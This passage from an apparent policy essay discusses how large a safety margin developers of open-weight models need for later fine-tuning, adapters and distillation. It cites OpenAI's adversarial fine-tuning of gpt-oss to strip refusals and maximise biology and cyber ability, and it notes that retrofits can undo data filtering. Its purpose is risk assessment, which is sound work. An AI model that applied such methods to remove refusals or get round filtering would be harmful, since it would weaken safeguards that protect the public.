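Recent guidance recommends that developers allow for later changes but gives no figure for how much. The most specific advice is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. An open model would then count as dangerous at a lower measured score than a closed one.

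They also point out that one skilled team can publish a modified model for everyone else to download. The margin should therefore reflect the best retrofit anyone is likely to publish, even if most users could never build it.

Few companies explain how they account for improvements made after training. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven scored 10% or less on how these improvements affect capability assessments, while Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Re-evaluation works for a hosted model, which the company can restrict if a new test goes badly, but it comes too late for published weights. The scores rate written commitments, so a company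 may do more testing than its policy promises.

Releasers also have no standard set of modifications to test. Casper and colleagues discuss fine-tuning, pruning, merging models and several other changes, but their list of threats doesn't include attaching an encoder for a new kind of input. They know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

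### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. They trained it to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 50 times the cost of Lee and colleagues' vision adapter experiments.

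Overall, the tuned models scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level of risk OpenAI calls High. The tuned models may have been slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

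The extra training helped little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because most of the remaining failures involved general agentic skills that the model had already practised extensively. A developer can therefore allow a smaller margin for an ability it has already trained extensively. Results from function-calling fine-tunes support this, since they barely changed Qwen3's scores on single calls. But Wallace and colleagues strengthened abilities that gpt-oss already had, and they describe no attempt to add images or speech, where a text model has much more to gain.

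Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their agent programs were simple. Most tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results were noisy. They also didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do.

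### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at capability levels below those considered hazardous. They also offer a unit that could help set its size. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement needs compute C′ to match it. Then

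compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on a given test as much as multiplying the training compute by five would. From published results, Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine gives a gain of over 20 and takes about 0.1% of the original training compute. They estimate a gain of about 10 for learning from a stronger model, which takes 2.5% of the original compute. These estimates come from older, mostly small models, and the team has little confidence in any single one.

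The conversion from points to compute is very sensitive to the number of points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and multiplying compute by k adds d points, then an enhancement that adds g points has a gain of k^(g/d). In one of the team's examples, 200 times the compute adds 20 points on a maths test, so an 8-point improvement has a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. On the same line, 16 points would correspond to a gain of about 69, and 40 points to a gain of 40,000.

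The unit works badly for a new kind of input, because no amount of extra text training would match a vision adapter on questions that need the image. One could still calculate a gain on MMMU-Pro from blind scores, but those barely changed with the size of the Qwen3 models, so the gain would look enormous because scale hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues warn about this kind of result. The share recovered is easier to use when deciding on a release.

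### A worked example

Suppose a text model scores 40 on some test without an added capability and a native version scores 80. These numbers are invented. With F as the floor, N as the native score and s as the share recovered,

margin = s × (N − F)

| Share recovered | Margin | Score to plan for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 80 |

Now suppose the developer considers the model too dangerous to publish at a score of T = 60. The share at which a retrofit reaches that score is

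s* = (T − F) / (N − F) = 20/40 = 0.5

The developer only needs to judge whether the share could exceed the break-even value of 0.5, but even that can be difficult. On MMMU-Pro, the adapter recovered 0.39 of the gap for GLM-5.2 and 0.56 for GLM-5.3, which came out two months later. A developer who relied on the GLM-5.2 result to decide about GLM-5.3 would have made the wrong choice.

The native score is often a guess too, because many text models have no native counterpart at release. If the true native score were 90 instead of 80, a share of 0.4 would add 20 points and bring the model exactly to the threshold.

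### Tasks that need several abilities

Tse and colleagues tell developers to concentrate on "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone can cause a particular harm. This can greatly change the margin. Suppose a task needs both vision and tool use, with a floor of 40 and a native score of 80 for each. A retrofit that recovers 0.4 of the gap in vision and all of it in tool use scores 56 and 80. Averaging the two gives 68, which is a margin of 28 points above the floor. If the weaker ability sets the limit, the margin is only 16. It would be about 7 if the retrofit recovered 0.17 of the vision gap, as the GLM-5.2 adapter did on BLINK.

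If instead the task has one step of each kind, the scores are success rates, and the steps are independent, the retrofit succeeds 0.56 × 0.80 = 45% of the time. The native model succeeds 64% of the time and the unmodified one 16%. The retrofit then recovers 0.6 of the gap on the whole task, a higher share than in vision alone.

A developer shouldn't rely on a weak ability staying weak. Training on a thousand examples more than doubled the frozen adapter's score on one BLINK task. Someone with a specific harmful purpose has a strong reason to train the model on the step it fails. They can also do that step themselves, for instance by describing an image in words, and leave the rest to the model.

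Some retrofits also weaken data filtering, a safeguard in which developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained this way could still answer questions on the filtered subject when its prompt included a relevant document. A longer context window or a search tool makes it easier to supply such documents. The margin for a filtered model should therefore include what it can do when given the missing information.

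### Reasons to assume full native quality

Released weights stay available indefinitely, and retrofits tend to improve after the first one appears, so the margin has to cover the best retrofit anyone builds while the model could still do harm. Early Llama 3 vision adapters, for example, would have been a poor guide to what Molmo2 later achieved.

However, some of that progress came from a newer backbone, as did most of the recent gain in Baseten's adapter. Outsiders may lose interest in an old backbone before they close the gap, which is a reason to expect less than full recovery on some models. But a developer can't count on this for a model that remains the best available for a harmful purpose.

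Better teachers for distillation will also become available. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation can't improve the largest existing models, because it requires a stronger model as the teacher. This limit is weaker for retrofits, since the teacher only has to be better at the missing ability. For example, a model that reasons less well than the backbone could still teach it to read diagrams.

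Retrofits can also outperform the native version available at release. Outsiders have already beaten developers' own models at fixing bugs and at pointing to things in videos. They do this mostly on narrow tasks they have trained for, but harmful tasks may be narrow too. Even a margin that assumes full native quality could therefore be too small for some harmful tasks.

### Reasons to allow less

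Retrofits still lag in some areas, notably basic visual perception, and outsiders have shown little beyond retrieval at a million tokens. A releaser who assumes that retrofits match natively trained models would overstate what users can do with them today. But the perception gap depends partly on training data, which a motivated group can collect, and nobody has published a serious attempt to match DeepSeek-V4 on hard million-token tasks. The releaser should reduce the margin more for a gap that skilled groups have tried and failed to close than for one that few have worked on.

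Retraining a backbone can reduce its text ability, but this is a weak reason for a smaller margin, because users can freeze the language model or keep the original for steps that need no image.

Cost protects large models somewhat better. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much compute and expertise to serve and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But the GLM-5.2 adapter was cheap to train, and others soon ran it with a compressed backbone. Cost is therefore a better reason to discount retrofits that retrain all the weights of a very large model than to discount adapters.

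The most serious objection is that large margins could keep useful models from being published. Tse and colleagues list independent safety research, private use on local machines and adaptation to neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that making original developers responsible for later modifications could lead them to restrict their models too much. They also doubt that a developer can predict the risks of every modification, and a developer who assumed the worst about each one might never publish anything.

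One approach is to judge a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. If people can already download a native model that does the dangerous task as well as a retrofit of the new backbone would, the retrofit adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by this marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

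A developer can also replace part of the assumption with a measurement by building a test adapter. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that safety requirements should fit their purpose without imposing an excessive burden. For a developer that has just trained a frontier model, building a test adapter easily meets that standard. If a serious attempt falls well short of the danger threshold on the bottleneck ability, the developer has grounds to plan for retrofits below native quality, though it should still add some margin for better data and teachers.

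Developers can also delay full release instead of cancelling it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai similarly let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. If partners could also fine-tune the model and attach encoders, the developer would get an early estimate of what retrofits can do.

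The remaining choice depends on how bad an error would be. Let p be the probability that a retrofit crosses the danger threshold, H the expected harm if it does, and B the benefit of releasing now. Release makes sense only if p × H is less than B. If p is 10%, the developer should withhold the model when the harm would be more than ten times the benefit. For a mass-casualty risk, H is so large that even a small chance of full recovery can justify withholding the model. For a risk such as more convincing spam, planning for the measured share is usually enough.

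### From benchmark scores to dangerous tasks

The worked example assumes that a test score corresponds to a level of danger, and benchmark gaps can't establish that. A developer can't infer from a score of 60 on exam questions with pictures whether a model can guide someone through a long practical task. Wallace and colleagues used tests chosen for their relevance to severe risks, and even those mostly covered key steps in isolation.

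A small gap in average score can also mean a large difference in usefulness. A retrofit that misreads one important label in ten may be useless for work where a single mistake ruins the result. If the user can check each attempt and try again, the same error rate may hardly matter. A retrofit that succeeds on 45% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, compared with 95% for a native model that succeeds on 64%.

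Wallace and colleagues mention other differences that evaluation scores don't measure, including how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run, and how often it makes things up. The share recovered on public benchmarks can help a developer decide which retrofits to build and test first. To set the margin for a particular danger, the developer needs to test those retrofits on tasks that resemble it and have experts in the field judge the results.
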